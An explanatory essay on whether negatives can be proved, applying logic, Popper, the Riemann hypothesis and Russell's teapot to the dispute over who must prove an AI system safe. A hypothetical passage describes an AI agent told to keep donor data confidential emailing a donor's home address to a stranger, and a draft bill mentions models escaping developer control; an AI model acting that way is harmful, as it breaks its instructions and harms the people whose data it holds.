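# Proving a negative, and whether the claim that an AI system is safe can be proved

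## The dispute and the terms it turns on

Proving a negative means showing that something does not exist or never happens, for instance that a lake holds no pike or that a computer program never crashes. According to a common saying, nobody can do this. People use the saying in arguments about religion, in courtrooms, and now regularly in the dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) is safe.

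That dispute contains two opposite demands. Some people ask the companies that build an AI system to prove that it is safe, and are often told that no one can prove a negative. Others ask the people who worry about the system to prove that it is dangerous, and are told that the burden of proof lies with whoever builds it. Both demands appear in *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay about evaluations, which are tests that experts use to try to find out whether an AI model (the trained program inside a product such as a chatbot) is dangerous. According to the essay, some people who work on evaluations assume that testers have to find evidence of danger, and that a model counts as safe by default if they find none. The essay argues that companies should instead prove their models safe.

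The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the argument about proving a negative in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter to readers of the newsletter The Batch. He had asked people who feared that AI might cause human extinction how they thought it could happen. They mentioned a malicious person using AI to make a bioweapon, and an AI system wiping out humanity inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species. Ng found these accounts too vague to assess, since they amounted to "it could happen", and he wrote that trying to prove it couldn't is "akin to proving a negative". He added that he also couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to destroy us. Ng is complaining both that the warnings are too vague to check and that nobody could refute them even if they were more specific.

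The best short general statement of the reply is older and does not mention AI. In *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, Tom Standage (2011), an editor at *The Economist*, answered a question from the website Edge about which scientific concept would improve everybody's thinking. He chose the fact that you can't prove a negative. He had lost count of the times people had demanded that some technology be "proven to do no harm", which he called impossible in the same way that proving there are no black swans is impossible. Even if people search for harm in every way they can think of and find none, the question is still open. So "lack of evidence of harm", he wrote, means both that the technology is safe as far as we can tell and that we still can't be sure. He concluded that people can show that a technology is definitely dangerous but can never show that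 it is definitely safe.

More than a billion people use AI systems. If each person made one request a day, a failure that occurs once in a hundred million requests would happen about ten times a day. Whether anyone can rule out such failures, and who has to try, affects how much harm people suffer and which useful systems they get.

### Existential and universal statements

Standage's asymmetry starts from the form of the two claims. Consider this pair:

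- Some input makes this system do harm.
- No input makes this system do harm.

An input is anything the system receives, such as a typed question or a document to read. What counts as harm is a separate, hard question, but we will assume for now that everyone agrees on the answer.

"Some input makes this system do harm" is an existential statement, a statement that at least one thing of some kind exists. "No input makes this system do harm" is a universal statement, a statement about every thing of some kind. The word "no" can hide this. But to say that no input makes the system do harm is to say of each input, one after another without exception, that it does not. Logicians write H(x) for "input x makes this system do harm", and the two statements then become:

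∃x H(x), "there is an x such that H(x)"

∀x ¬H(x), "for every x, not H(x)"

The statements "some input makes the system do harm" and "no input makes the system do harm" are negations of each other, so exactly one is true, even if nobody ever finds out which.

Existential and universal statements differ in what it takes to find out whether they are true. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on the evidence behind safety claims, describes a charity that uses an AI agent, a system that can act as well as answer, to help manage its donor records. The agent can query the database and send emails, and the charity has told it not to disclose confidential information. Suppose a staff member types an oddly worded question and the agent emails a donor's home address to a stranger. That question is a witness, a single case that proves an existential statement true. It proves that some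 input makes this system do harm, and no other input needs to be tried. The same question is also a counterexample to the universal statement "no input makes this system do harm", which it proves false.

A question that the agent handles properly settles neither statement. It is consistent with the universal statement, but also with the existential one, because some other input may be the harmful one. The same is true of the next question the agent handles properly. Proving the universal statement requires either checking every input or giving a general argument that applies to all of them.

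Someone trying to prove that an AI system is dangerous needs only one harmful case and will recognize it once they have it, but it may be hard to find. The harmful input may be one among trillions, and if the system is in fact harmless, there is none to find. Even a year of failed searching doesn't prove that the existential statement is false. Doing so would require proving the universal statement, which is the task the other side objected to.

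Claims about real AI systems are rarely as tidy as this pair. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risk that people lose control of AI, observed in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't generally make structured, standardized claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or falsify. If a company calls its model safe without saying which harms it means and under what conditions, it may tell a critic who produces a bad output that the claim never covered such cases. Ng had the same problem with warnings that were too vague for him to check. Until someone specifies the claim, nobody can say what would count as a witness for it or a counterexample to it.

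### Three senses of "prove"

The word "prove" is also ambiguous. People use it in at least three senses, and some of the dispute about safety probably arises because they have different senses in mind.

In mathematics, to prove a claim is to deduce it from premises by steps that cannot lead from truth to falsehood. Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles covers every triangle, so measuring triangles would add nothing to it. But its certainty depends on its premises. Euclid assumed a flat surface, and the angles of a large triangle on the Earth's surface add up to more than two right angles.

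Scientists and doctors usually mean something weaker by "proof". When a doctor says that trials have proved that a drug works, she means that the evidence makes it very probable. Proof of this kind comes in degrees, and later evidence can undo it. Much of what people say about AI systems rests on evidence of this sort, and they easily overstate what it shows. In *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, the charity runs 10,000 tests and its agent never leaks anything. Someone might then report that the testers saw no leak, that the model passed the test suite, that the system will not leak when staff start using it, or even that it cannot leak. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before. The essay attributes much of the confusion about AI safety to people moving from "we saw no leak" to "it cannot leak" without noticing.

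Lawyers use "prove" in a third sense. A lawyer proves her case when the court accepts it, and officials who certify aircraft or approve medicines have a role similar to the court's. In this sense, proving a claim means satisfying whoever has to decide. The decision-maker may accept a false claim or reject a true one, and has to decide by some date with the evidence available by then. Officials may be satisfied by a deduction or by a body of test results. AI developers have begun to offer safety cases, which can draw on both. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

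The meaning of the demand "prove that it is safe" depends on the sense of "prove". Someone who hears a demand for deduction, and who thinks nobody could meet it for a modern AI system, will take it as a call to ban the technology. Someone thinking of aircraft will hear a request for a thick file of evidence that a competent official can read and accept. Standage's argument concerns evidence. He describes repeated searches for harm and points out that they never add up to certainty, but he does not discuss how much evidence short of certainty should satisfy a regulator.

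### Burden and standard of proof

The standard of proof is how strong the support for a claim must be. The burden of proof is the duty to support a claim, together with the rule for what people assume if the support fails. Russell's teapot and Hitchens's razor, two well-known devices from arguments about religion, both concern the burden of proof.

American courts distinguish the burden of proof from the standard of proof. The side that brings the case has the burden in both criminal trials and ordinary civil suits, but the standard is far higher in criminal trials. A person who sues usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a jury that thinks the defendant probably did it should still acquit.

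As that last case suggests, the rule about what happens when a side fails to prove its claim matters as much as the rule about who has to speak first. Suppose testers spend a month with a new model and find nothing alarming, but cannot say much about what they might have missed. Under the norm that *Shifting the burden of proof* criticizes, the model counts as safe. If the company has to show that the model is safe, the same evidence may not be enough, in which case its release is delayed.

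A draft US law from 2026 puts the burden of proof on the side that considers a model dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had been circulating the draft in Congress when Politico published it in October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model is dangerous. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These conditions define what the department must prove, but they don't set the standard of proof, which is how firmly the judge must be convinced.

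The draft would give the department little help in meeting this burden. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who assess the model. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, the wording that would override some state laws.

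*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposed nearly the reverse, shifting the burden to developers of high-risk AI, who would have to present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds that a regulator sets. This also changes the claim, since a company can keep a risk below a threshold even if some inputs make its system do harm. Someone who objects that developers cannot prove a negative would need to say whether the objection applies to this more modest claim.

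People who have to prove fault sometimes call their task impossible too. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument for a model bill on strict liability, the legal rule that whoever causes a harm pays for it even if they took reasonable care. The institute says that requiring victims to prove negligence or a defect is "an impossible burden" because a few companies made the choices about design, training and safety inside their own labs. The obstacle here is access to evidence, not the logical form of the claim. The victim already has a witness, since the harm has happened. Evidence of negligence may well exist in the company's files, but the victim cannot see it, and under strict liability would not need it.

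## Whether a negative can be proved

Ng used the saying about negatives without defending it, as most people do, and Standage supported it mainly with the black swans. The philosopher Steven Hales called the belief "flatly, 100% wrong" in *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005). He was writing for skeptics, who argue against claims about Bigfoot, alien abductions and the like, and he thought they conceded too easily that a negative can't be proved. In the version that *Skeptic* magazine ran in 2007, Hales gave the example of the magazine's publisher, Michael Shermer, who had conceded this in a television interview. The interviewer, the comedian Stephen Colbert, answered that in that case belief in anything is possible.

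### Hales's case against the saying

The saying is a universal statement about negatives, so one proved negative is enough to refute it. Hales offers the law of non-contradiction, that no statement is both true and false. This law is a negative, and logicians can derive it without premises. Cor ad Cor's online essay *Proving negatives* points out that listing negatives nobody can prove doesn't defend the saying; anyone who rejects it claims only that people can prove some negatives.

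Hales also applies the saying to itself. "You can't prove a negative" is a negative, so proving it would show it to be false. Cor ad Cor makes the same argument, and mentions a Jesuit friend who hates such reasoning because, like picking your own pocket, it leaves you no richer. The friend has a point, since the argument shows only that nobody can prove the saying, and a statement that nobody can prove may still be true. The law of non-contradiction is a stronger objection to the saying.

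Hales adds that people can reword any claim as a negative. By the rule of double negation, any statement P is equivalent to not-not-P, so a woman who can prove that she exists can prove in one more step that she is not nonexistent. People who say that you can't prove a negative aren't thinking of claims like that, but the example shows that the word "not" can't be what makes a claim hard to prove, since adding it twice doesn't change what the proof requires.

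A defender of the saying may narrow it to negatives about what the world contains. People have searched for Bigfoot and found no credible evidence, but he might be somewhere they haven't looked. Hales replies that this uncertainty comes from induction, reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, which never gives certainty about anything, positive or negative. People who had seen only white swans inferred that all swans are white, until black ones turned up in Australia. We rely on induction anyway, as when we expect water and not chocolate from the kitchen tap. Hales concludes that you can prove a negative "at least as much as you can prove anything ...".

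That conclusion is too strong. "All swans are white" is a universal statement that means the same as "no swan is any color but white", so Hales's example of an uncertain positive claim is a negative claim, even though it doesn't contain the word "not". A fairer comparison would be with an existential statement, such as "there is a black swan in Australia". A clear sighting of one such bird proves that about as firmly as observation can prove anything, whereas "there are no black swans" would still be uncertain after a million sightings of white ones. Perhaps neither claim can be proved with absolute certainty, but getting close takes far more evidence for the negative one. The saying is false as worded, but people who use it have usually noticed this difference.

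In *The New Atheism*, the philosopher Michael Antony (2010) considered whether the saying "you can't prove a negative" holds for proofs that give certainty and for proofs that only make a claim probable. He was answering atheists who used the saying to justify not giving evidence that there is no God, and he also rejected their appeal to the burden of proof. Some negatives can be proved with certainty. Mathematicians can prove that there is no greatest prime number, and anyone can prove that there are no round squares, because the idea contradicts itself. Many other negatives can't be proved with certainty, but neither can positive claims such as "there are electrons" or "there are tables".

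The test of probability gives a similar result. Antony can easily establish that there is no pomegranate in his hand and that there are no snow-capped mountains in the Sahara. It may be impossible to establish that the Sombrero Galaxy contains no sombreros, but nobody can establish that it contains one either. Nor can anyone establish that Aristotle sneezed on his twentieth birthday. That claim is an existential statement about a single day, so its form should make it easy to prove, but the evidence has vanished. Similarly, the victim in a negligence suit may lack access to a company's files. A claim can therefore be hard to prove for reasons unrelated to whether it is negative or even universal.

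### Three ways of proving a negative

Antony's greatest prime is an example of proof by contradiction, in which we suppose that the thing exists and derive something impossible. A prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. Suppose there is a greatest prime, and call it p. Multiply together all the primes up to p, add 1, and call the result N:

N = (2 × 3 × 5 × … × p) + 1

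Every whole number above 1 has at least one prime divisor, so some prime q divides N. But q cannot be any of the primes up to p, because dividing N by any of those leaves a remainder of 1. So q is a prime greater than p, which contradicts the assumption that p was the greatest prime. If p is 13, for example, N is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509, and both are primes greater than 13.

This proof takes a few lines and covers infinitely many numbers without anyone checking the primes one by one. It is possible because "prime" has an exact definition and the argument uses only that definition and basic arithmetic. Nobody can prove in this way that Bigfoot doesn't exist, because the idea of a large ape living in the woods isn't contradictory.

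A complete search of a bounded place can prove that a physical thing isn't there. Antony can inspect his whole hand, and he would notice a pomegranate if he were holding one. Cor ad Cor makes the same point about an elephant in a pocket. The search must cover the whole place, and the searcher must be able to recognize the thing. The place can be large. Someone could prove that a lake holds no pike by draining it, but a day's fishing without a bite would prove very little. The result may also hold only for a while. Cor ad Cor recounts that when the muffler fell off a car in July 2003, "the muffler is not on my car" was true and easy to prove, but only until a mechanic fixed the car about an hour later.

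When nobody can drain the lake, we can instead work out what we would have observed if the thing existed, and then show that we did not observe it. Logicians call this modus tollens: if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P. Hales applies it to unicorns. If unicorns had existed, there would be evidence of them in the fossil record; there is no such evidence; therefore unicorns never existed. If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Hales anticipates the objection that he hasn't proved the premises. He replies that if we had to prove the premises of every argument, and then the premises of those proofs, we would never finish proving anything.

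He is right about that, but some premises are better supported than others. Fossils form rarely, and a small population of unicorns might have left none. Physicists had a better premise when they used the same form of argument against the aether, the medium they once thought carried light as air carries sound. If the Earth were moving through an aether, its motion should have affected measurements of the speed of light, and careful experiments found no effect. Even so, some physicists defended the aether for a while by denying the first premise. They proposed that objects moving through the aether shrink slightly, which would hide the effect.

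If the first premise is only probable, the conclusion is only probable too, and we can work out how probable. An empty net is stronger evidence that the lake has no pike if the net was more likely to catch one when pike were there. Suppose we first put the chance that the lake holds pike at 50%, and that a survey with nets would catch at least one 95 times out of 100 if it does. An empty net then lowers the chance of pike to about 5%. If the nets were poor and would catch a pike only 20 times out of 100, the chance would fall only to about 44%.

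### What is true in the saying

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, the philosopher of science Karl Popper explained whether observation can verify or refute negatives. He distinguished strictly universal statements, which cover every place and time, from strictly existential statements, which are statements that something exists somewhere, at some time. "All ravens are black" is strictly universal. One white raven would refute it, but no number of black ravens can verify it, because nobody can search the whole world, including its past and future. For the same reason, no observation can refute the strictly existential statement "There are white ravens", though one white raven would verify it.

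Popper noticed that the laws of nature are negatives of this kind. The law of conservation of energy, for example, implies that there is no perpetual motion machine. Physicists rely on the law even though observation can never verify it and one working machine would refute it. Anyone who dismisses a claim on the ground that nobody can prove a negative would have to dismiss much of physics too.

An existential statement that no observation could refute becomes testable with enough detail. The periodic table led chemists to expect an element with atomic number 72, but according to Popper all attempts to find it failed until the physicist Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties. They found the element, hafnium, in 1923. No number of failed searches could refute "element 72 exists somewhere", but a search could refute "element 72 resembles zirconium and occurs in zirconium ores", because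 chemists would know where to look and what they should find there. Ng's summary of the warnings about human extinction, "it could happen", also lacks such detail, so no observation counts against it.

Universal statements are hard to verify whether or not they contain a negative word. An answer on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers take questions from the public, compares the claim that no swan is black with the claim that every elk likes mushrooms. The second claim is affirmative but just as hard to verify, because both are universal.

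Some universal statements can be verified by checking every case. Popper's example is the claim that no human being now living on Earth is taller than a certain height, say eight feet. It has the same logical form as the claim about ravens, but it covers a finite number of people, so someone with enough time could measure them all. A complete search will prove a negative if the statement's domain, the range of things it covers, is bounded and small enough to search. If the domain is unbounded, nobody can finish checking it case by case, and a proof needs a general argument like the one about primes. A finite domain can also be too large to check in practice.

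People can't verify a universal statement about an unbounded domain by checking cases one at a time, and to that extent the saying is true. Standage was right that searching for harm in this way never ends in certainty. That doesn't rule out proving the absence of harm in some other way.

### Trillions of zeros and one proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a negative that mathematicians have attacked both by checking cases and by looking for a general argument. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. For any complex number s with a real part greater than 1, it is the sum

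ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every other complex number except 1. The zeros of the function are the values of s at which it equals zero. Some of them, called trivial, are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All the others have a real part between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that their real part is always exactly 1/2. If we draw the complex numbers as points on a plane, those with real part 1/2 form a vertical line. The hypothesis is then that no nontrivial zero lies off that line, and a single zero off the line would have refuted it.

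Mathematicians have searched for a zero off the line. Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10¹²*, established that the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 nontrivial zeros above the horizontal axis are all on the line. These zeros reach a height, or imaginary part, of about three trillion. Their program followed a function related to zeta along the line and counted its sign changes, each of which marks a zero, so they did not need to calculate each zero precisely. They then used a variation on a method of Alan Turing's to confirm that they had accounted for every zero up to that height, so none could be off the line. The work took about 7.5 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for one hour).

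This complete search of a bounded region did prove a negative, that no zero up to that height lies off the line. It did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros higher up, and no one could safely assume that a pattern would continue because it had held twelve trillion times. Platt and Trudgian mention a pattern that lasts much longer and then fails. It concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x, and li(x), a well-known formula that approximates π(x). Jan Büthe showed that π(x) is smaller than li(x) for every x from 2 to 10¹⁹, which is ten million trillion. But J. E. Littlewood had proved in 1914 that each overtakes the other infinitely often. A witness is usually the easiest way to prove an existential statement, but Littlewood's proof gave no example of an x at which π(x) is larger.

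*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the general argument with Anthropic's Claude and announced it on November 20, 2026. He released it in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs so that a computer can check every step. The proof ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors, and several proof-checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. The communities also checked that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis itself and not a slightly different statement. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of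 the hypothesis, which experts had vetted carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it. The communities used two independent tools to confirm that this statement matched Alpöge's theorem exactly.

Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof himself and found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which Lean users ordinarily accept. Like Euclid's theorem about triangles, the proof is certain only given its premises. But these are very modest, and none of them is about how many zeros anyone has examined.

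The general proof was shorter than a check of a small part of the domain. A week before Alpöge's announcement, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon the results of a project that had used Lean to verify the hypothesis up to a height of 10⁸, a range that contains about 248 million nontrivial zeros. The verification took 240 million lines of code, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines, and more than 240,000 hours of processor time. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the full proof that takes only about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein reported the next day that it had passed all his checks. The project would have to check more zeros to reach greater heights, whereas the general proof covers all of them. The hard part was finding that proof, which took mathematicians 167 years.

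### Negatives in court

Courts often deal with negatives. A defendant with an alibi proves that he was not at the scene of the crime by proving that he was somewhere else. A prosecutor can show that a driver had no license by searching the official register, which is bounded and can be searched completely. Yet lawyers and judges also repeat the saying that a negative cannot be proved, and some legal scholars have objected, including Kevin Saunders in *The Mythic Difficulty in Proving a Negative* (*Seton Hall Law Review*, 1985). For some claims, though, the difficulty is real. A woman who has to prove that in twenty years she never promised to sell her house must account for a great many conversations that no register covers.

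American federal courts have also applied the saying to claims that are not negatives in this sense. *The Negative Effect Fallacy* (2017) attributes the mistake to confusing a negative in philosophy, which is a denial that something exists or happens, with a negative in arithmetic, which is a number below zero. In *Elkins v. United States* (1960), for example, the Supreme Court discussed whether police make fewer illegal searches if courts exclude the evidence those searches produce. The justices doubted that data could ever settle the question, since "it is never easy to prove a negative".

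But a rule that reduces illegal searches has a negative effect only in the arithmetical sense. Suppose police forces with the rule make an average of 80 illegal searches a year, and otherwise similar forces without it make 100. The effect is −20. If forces with the rule averaged 120 instead, the effect would be +20, and a statistician would calculate it in the same way from the same kind of data. It may well be hard to count illegal searches or to find forces similar enough to compare, but neither task would be easier if the effect were positive.

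"The rule has no effect" is a negative in the philosophical sense, and data cannot prove that an effect is exactly zero. With enough data, though, a statistician may be able to show with high confidence that the rule raises or lowers the number of illegal searches by less than one a year, and a court may need no more precision than that.

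## Russell's teapot

The philosopher Bertrand Russell used an imaginary teapot orbiting the Sun to argue that being unable to prove something doesn't exist is no reason to believe in it. People now also use the teapot outside arguments about religion, often to dismiss a claim as not worth investigating. Russell drew two conclusions from it, six years apart, and the second needs an additional premise.

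### The article and a forerunner

The teapot comes from *Is There a God?*, an article Russell wrote in 1952 for the London magazine *Illustrated*. The magazine had published an interview with him that January, and it offered him a hundred guineas for about 3,000 words on deism and atheism to introduce a series on religion. Russell dictated the article in early March, and an assistant editor, Stanley Jackson, thanked him for "a most stimulating piece of writing". But *Illustrated* never printed it, for unknown reasons. The article first appeared in Russell's *Collected Papers* in 1997.

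The historian J. B. Bury had made much the same argument in *A History of Freedom of Thought* (1913). He objected to people who speak as if nobody may reject a theological doctrine without proving it false. If someone told you that a planet of the star Sirius had a race of donkeys who speak English and spend their time discussing eugenics, Bury wrote, you could not disprove it, but that would be no reason to believe it. He added that some people would come to believe it if they heard it often enough.

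### The argument of 1952

By the time Russell reaches the teapot, near the end of the article, he has rejected several arguments for the existence of God. He has also discussed the view that God is not omnipotent but is doing his best. Russell doesn't think anyone can prove this view false, but he sees no positive reason to hold it. He then complains that orthodox believers often speak as though skeptics had to disprove received dogmas. His argument against them has five steps:

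1. Someone asserts that a china teapot is orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars, and adds that it is too small for even the most powerful telescopes to reveal.
2. Nobody can disprove this assertion.
3. Even so, it would be nonsense to say that people have no right to doubt it.
4. So the fact that nobody can disprove a claim does not oblige anyone to believe it.
5. So people who want others to accept a dogma have to give reasons for it, and cannot simply challenge skeptics to disprove it.

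"There is a china teapot between the Earth and Mars" is an existential statement about a bounded region. In principle someone could search the region, but even a flat ring between the two orbits has about 180 million times the area of the Earth's surface. Searching by telescope would be easier, but Russell specifies that the teapot is too small for telescopes to detect, so astronomers would see nothing whether it was there or not.

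The teapot is a counterexample to the universal statement that nobody may reasonably doubt a claim that nobody can disprove. The argument works even if God and the teapot have nothing else in common besides the fact that nobody can disprove their existence. We can also reach step 4 without relying on Russell's sense of what is nonsense. If nobody can detect the teapot, nobody can disprove either the statement that it exists or the statement that it doesn't. Anyone who had to believe whatever nobody can disprove would have to believe both.

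This conclusion gives no reason to think that either the teapot or God doesn't exist. Russell ends the article by saying only that there is no reason to believe the dogmas of traditional theology, and he bases that on his objections to the arguments for them. He uses the teapot to answer a believer who has run out of arguments and replies that Russell hasn't disproved the dogmas.

Russell anticipated the objection that many people believe in God and nobody believes in the teapot. He wrote that if ancient books affirmed the teapot and children learned about it at school, people would think anyone who doubted it eccentric, and would send the doubter to a psychiatrist in an enlightened age or to the Inquisitor in an earlier one. He also pointed out that each theological opinion has prevailed only in certain parts of the world. Wide agreement can be evidence when people have reached it independently,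 but children who learn a doctrine at school have not reached it that way.

Russell used the teapot again in a 1956 letter to William Follis. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 23641* (1996), an entry in the catalog of Russell's archives, quotes the letter's cautious version of the saying about negatives: "To prove non-existence is almost always impossible." Russell said he had no proof that the Olympian gods, Satan or the Christian God did not exist, and maintained only that there was no positive evidence for them. He added that Follis would think belief in the teapot absurd even if Russell said it gave him much spiritual comfort.

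### The argument of 1958

Two years later, Russell went further in answering a correspondent who had asked whether he was an atheist or an agnostic. Philosophers usually define atheism as the claim that there is no God, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017), while many people use "agnostic" for someone who believes neither that there is a God nor that there isn't. Russell answered that by strict philosophical standards he ought to call himself an agnostic, but that by those standards we also doubt whether material objects exist and whether the world is more than five minutes old. For all practical purposes, he said, he was an atheist. Nobody can prove that there is no teapot between the Earth and Mars, he wrote, but nobody thinks it likely enough "to be taken into account in practice". He thought the Christian God just as unlikely.

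In 1952 Russell had said that people may doubt the teapot. He was now saying that they may ignore it, which requires a premise about probability. The failure to find any evidence can't supply that premise. We can see why from Bayes's rule, which tells us how to revise the odds on a claim after a search finds nothing:

odds after the search = odds before × (chance of finding nothing if the teapot exists ÷ chance of finding nothing if it doesn't)

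Russell made his teapot too small to see, so a search is certain to find nothing whether or not the teapot exists, and finding nothing doesn't change the odds. Someone who gave the teapot one chance in a trillion before the search should give it the same chance afterwards, and so should someone who gave it an even chance. We think the teapot is very unlikely because of what we already know about teapots and space.

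In the letter, Russell gives no argument that God is equally unlikely. In the 1952 article he had at least offered evidence against one kind of God, by arguing that an omnipotent creator who afflicts thousands of people with cancer every year could not be loving. But the strength of that argument doesn't depend on the teapot. Russell also didn't discuss how small a probability has to be before we may ignore it in practice, which depends partly on what is at stake. A one-in-a-million chance of rain is no reason to carry an umbrella, but an airline would not ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a wing will come off on the next flight.

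The biologist Richard Dawkins made the teapot famous again in *The God Delusion* (2006), where he used it against people who say that belief and disbelief in God deserve equal respect because science cannot settle whether God exists. The teapot refutes that inference, since science cannot strictly settle whether the teapot exists either, and nobody gives it an even chance. But it doesn't show how likely God's existence is. In *Why god isn't really a teapot*, a post on a University of Oxford ethics blog, Furberg complains that people now use Russell's example to argue that no rational person who accepts the methods of science should believe in God, an argument with "considerably more 'bite'" than Russell's own.

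### Evidence against the teapot

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga objected to the comparison in a 2014 interview in *The New York Times*. He argued that we have a great deal of evidence against the teapot, while the comparison assumes there is none either way. As far as we know, he said, a teapot could get into orbit around the Sun only if some country launched it. He thought no country able to do so would be frivolous enough to try, and that such a launch would have been widely reported. In 2018 SpaceX launched a car into an orbit around the Sun that crosses the orbit of Mars, which weakens his claim that nobody would launch something so frivolous. But that launch was widely reported, so the lack of news about a teapot is still evidence against one. The evidence was even stronger when Russell wrote his article, because no country had yet put anything into orbit.

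Russell could accept all of this in 1958, since he was already relying on the teapot being unlikely. His 1952 argument also stands if "disprove" is meant strictly, because Plantinga has shown only that the teapot is very improbable. If "disprove" means only "show to be very improbable", Russell needs another example, such as the claim that Aristotle sneezed on his twentieth birthday. Nobody can show that this claim is even improbable, but that doesn't oblige anyone to believe it.

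The objection is a bigger problem for people who use the teapot to argue that we should reject any claim that lacks evidence. Sharlow's *The End of the Teapot Argument for Atheism* tests this by replacing the teapot with an oblong rock that has two craters. Even if no astronomer has ever observed such a rock between the Earth and Mars, nobody should conclude that there isn't one, because space contains many rocks, and many of them are oblong or cratered. Sharlow makes the same point about an unknown sparrow-sized bird in the interior of the Amazon jungle. We have no evidence for that bird, but few people would bet their lives that it doesn't exist. It is sensible to leave open whether the rock and the bird exist, whereas we disbelieve in the teapot. Since all three claims lack direct evidence, the lack of evidence can't explain why we treat them differently.

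Sharlow concludes that the teapot argument for atheism is circular because it starts with an object we already know is improbable and concludes that we shouldn't believe in it. He is right that the example can't show that God is improbable, but he goes too far in saying that we learn nothing new from it. Some people think they have to treat a claim as an open question unless they can disprove it, and the teapot shows them that they don't follow that rule themselves.

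### Prior probability

In "Russell's China Teapot" (2012), Peter van Inwagen tried to work out the form of Russell's argument. According to *The Right to Believe*, Bishop's review of the book containing the chapter, van Inwagen considers whether Russell means that anyone who has no reason to believe a thing exists may conclude that it doesn't. If so, the argument is a fallacy. Before someone tosses a fair coin, you have no sufficient reason to believe it will land heads, but you should give heads a probability of one half rather than rule it out. Van Inwagen thinks we should reject the teapot because, given what we know, its prior probability (its probability before anyone looks for it) is vanishingly small. He gives reasons for that low figure, and says that at least some of us have no reasons of that kind for giving God a low prior probability.

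One reader of the blog exapologist (2012) replied that philosophers have long questioned whether the concept of God is coherent, while nobody has questioned the coherence of the teapot. The reader added that disputes about prior probabilities are notoriously hard to resolve. That is true, but it helps van Inwagen more than Russell, because Russell's second conclusion requires God to be as improbable as the teapot, and he can't establish that if nobody can settle the prior probability of God. Another reader suggested that people find God plausible partly because they have heard about God so often. This resembles Bury's remark about the donkeys, and it may explain why many people start with a high prior probability, but it doesn't show that the correct one is low.

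A third reader objected that Russell never makes the argument van Inwagen attacks. This is a fair defense of the 1952 passage, in which Russell doesn't conclude that the teapot does not exist. In 1958 he did treat God as too unlikely to matter, but he stated the premise about probability openly. People commit the fallacy van Inwagen describes when they draw Russell's stronger conclusion from his modest premises.

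### Explanations and physical things

Brian Garvey (2010) raises a different objection in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, which doesn't depend on how improbable anyone thinks God is. He argues that people who disagree about the teapot can agree about every other feature of the world, but an atheist and a theist can't. The theist says that the universe exists, and is as it is, because of God. The atheist must hold either that something else explains it or that it has no explanation. So the atheist also makes a claim about why there is a universe, and can't present atheism as a mere refusal to believe in one more object.

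The contrast is less sharp than Garvey suggests. Teapots don't form in space, so someone who believes in Russell's teapot must also believe in a secret launch or something equally odd. They will therefore disagree with other people about more than the teapot, though that disagreement would be small compared with one about why anything exists.

The best reply to Garvey comes from Russell's own article. Russell compares the argument that everything has a cause, and that there must therefore be a First Cause, to a story about a thinker who believed that the Earth rests on an elephant and the elephant on a tortoise. When asked what the tortoise rested on, the thinker suggested changing the subject. Russell's point is that explanations have to stop somewhere. If the theist may leave God unexplained, the atheist may leave the universe unexplained, without claiming to know anything that the theist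 doesn't. Robbie (2018), a master's student, suggested another reply in *Brian Garvey's "Absence of Evidence, Evidence of Absence"*. The atheist can compare the teapot with the claim that God explains the universe, instead of with the claim that God exists. The comparison then concerns an explanation, as Garvey wanted. But it works only if that explanation is as improbable as the teapot, so the atheist still has to argue for the missing premise.

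Eric Reitan, in *Is God a Delusion?* (2008), objected that a teapot is physical, so someone could in principle verify its existence. What we know about the physical world gives us some reason to think that no teapot is out there. It gives us no similar reason to think that there is no God, since most theists don't think of God as physical. Vallicella, a philosopher who accepts what Russell says about the burden of proof, agrees with Reitan on this point. He adds that nobody has ever offered an argument for the teapot, whereas philosophers have offered many for God, including arguments from the existence of contingent things, from consciousness and from morality. He thinks that none of them compels belief, but he thinks the same of every argument for a substantial philosophical claim.

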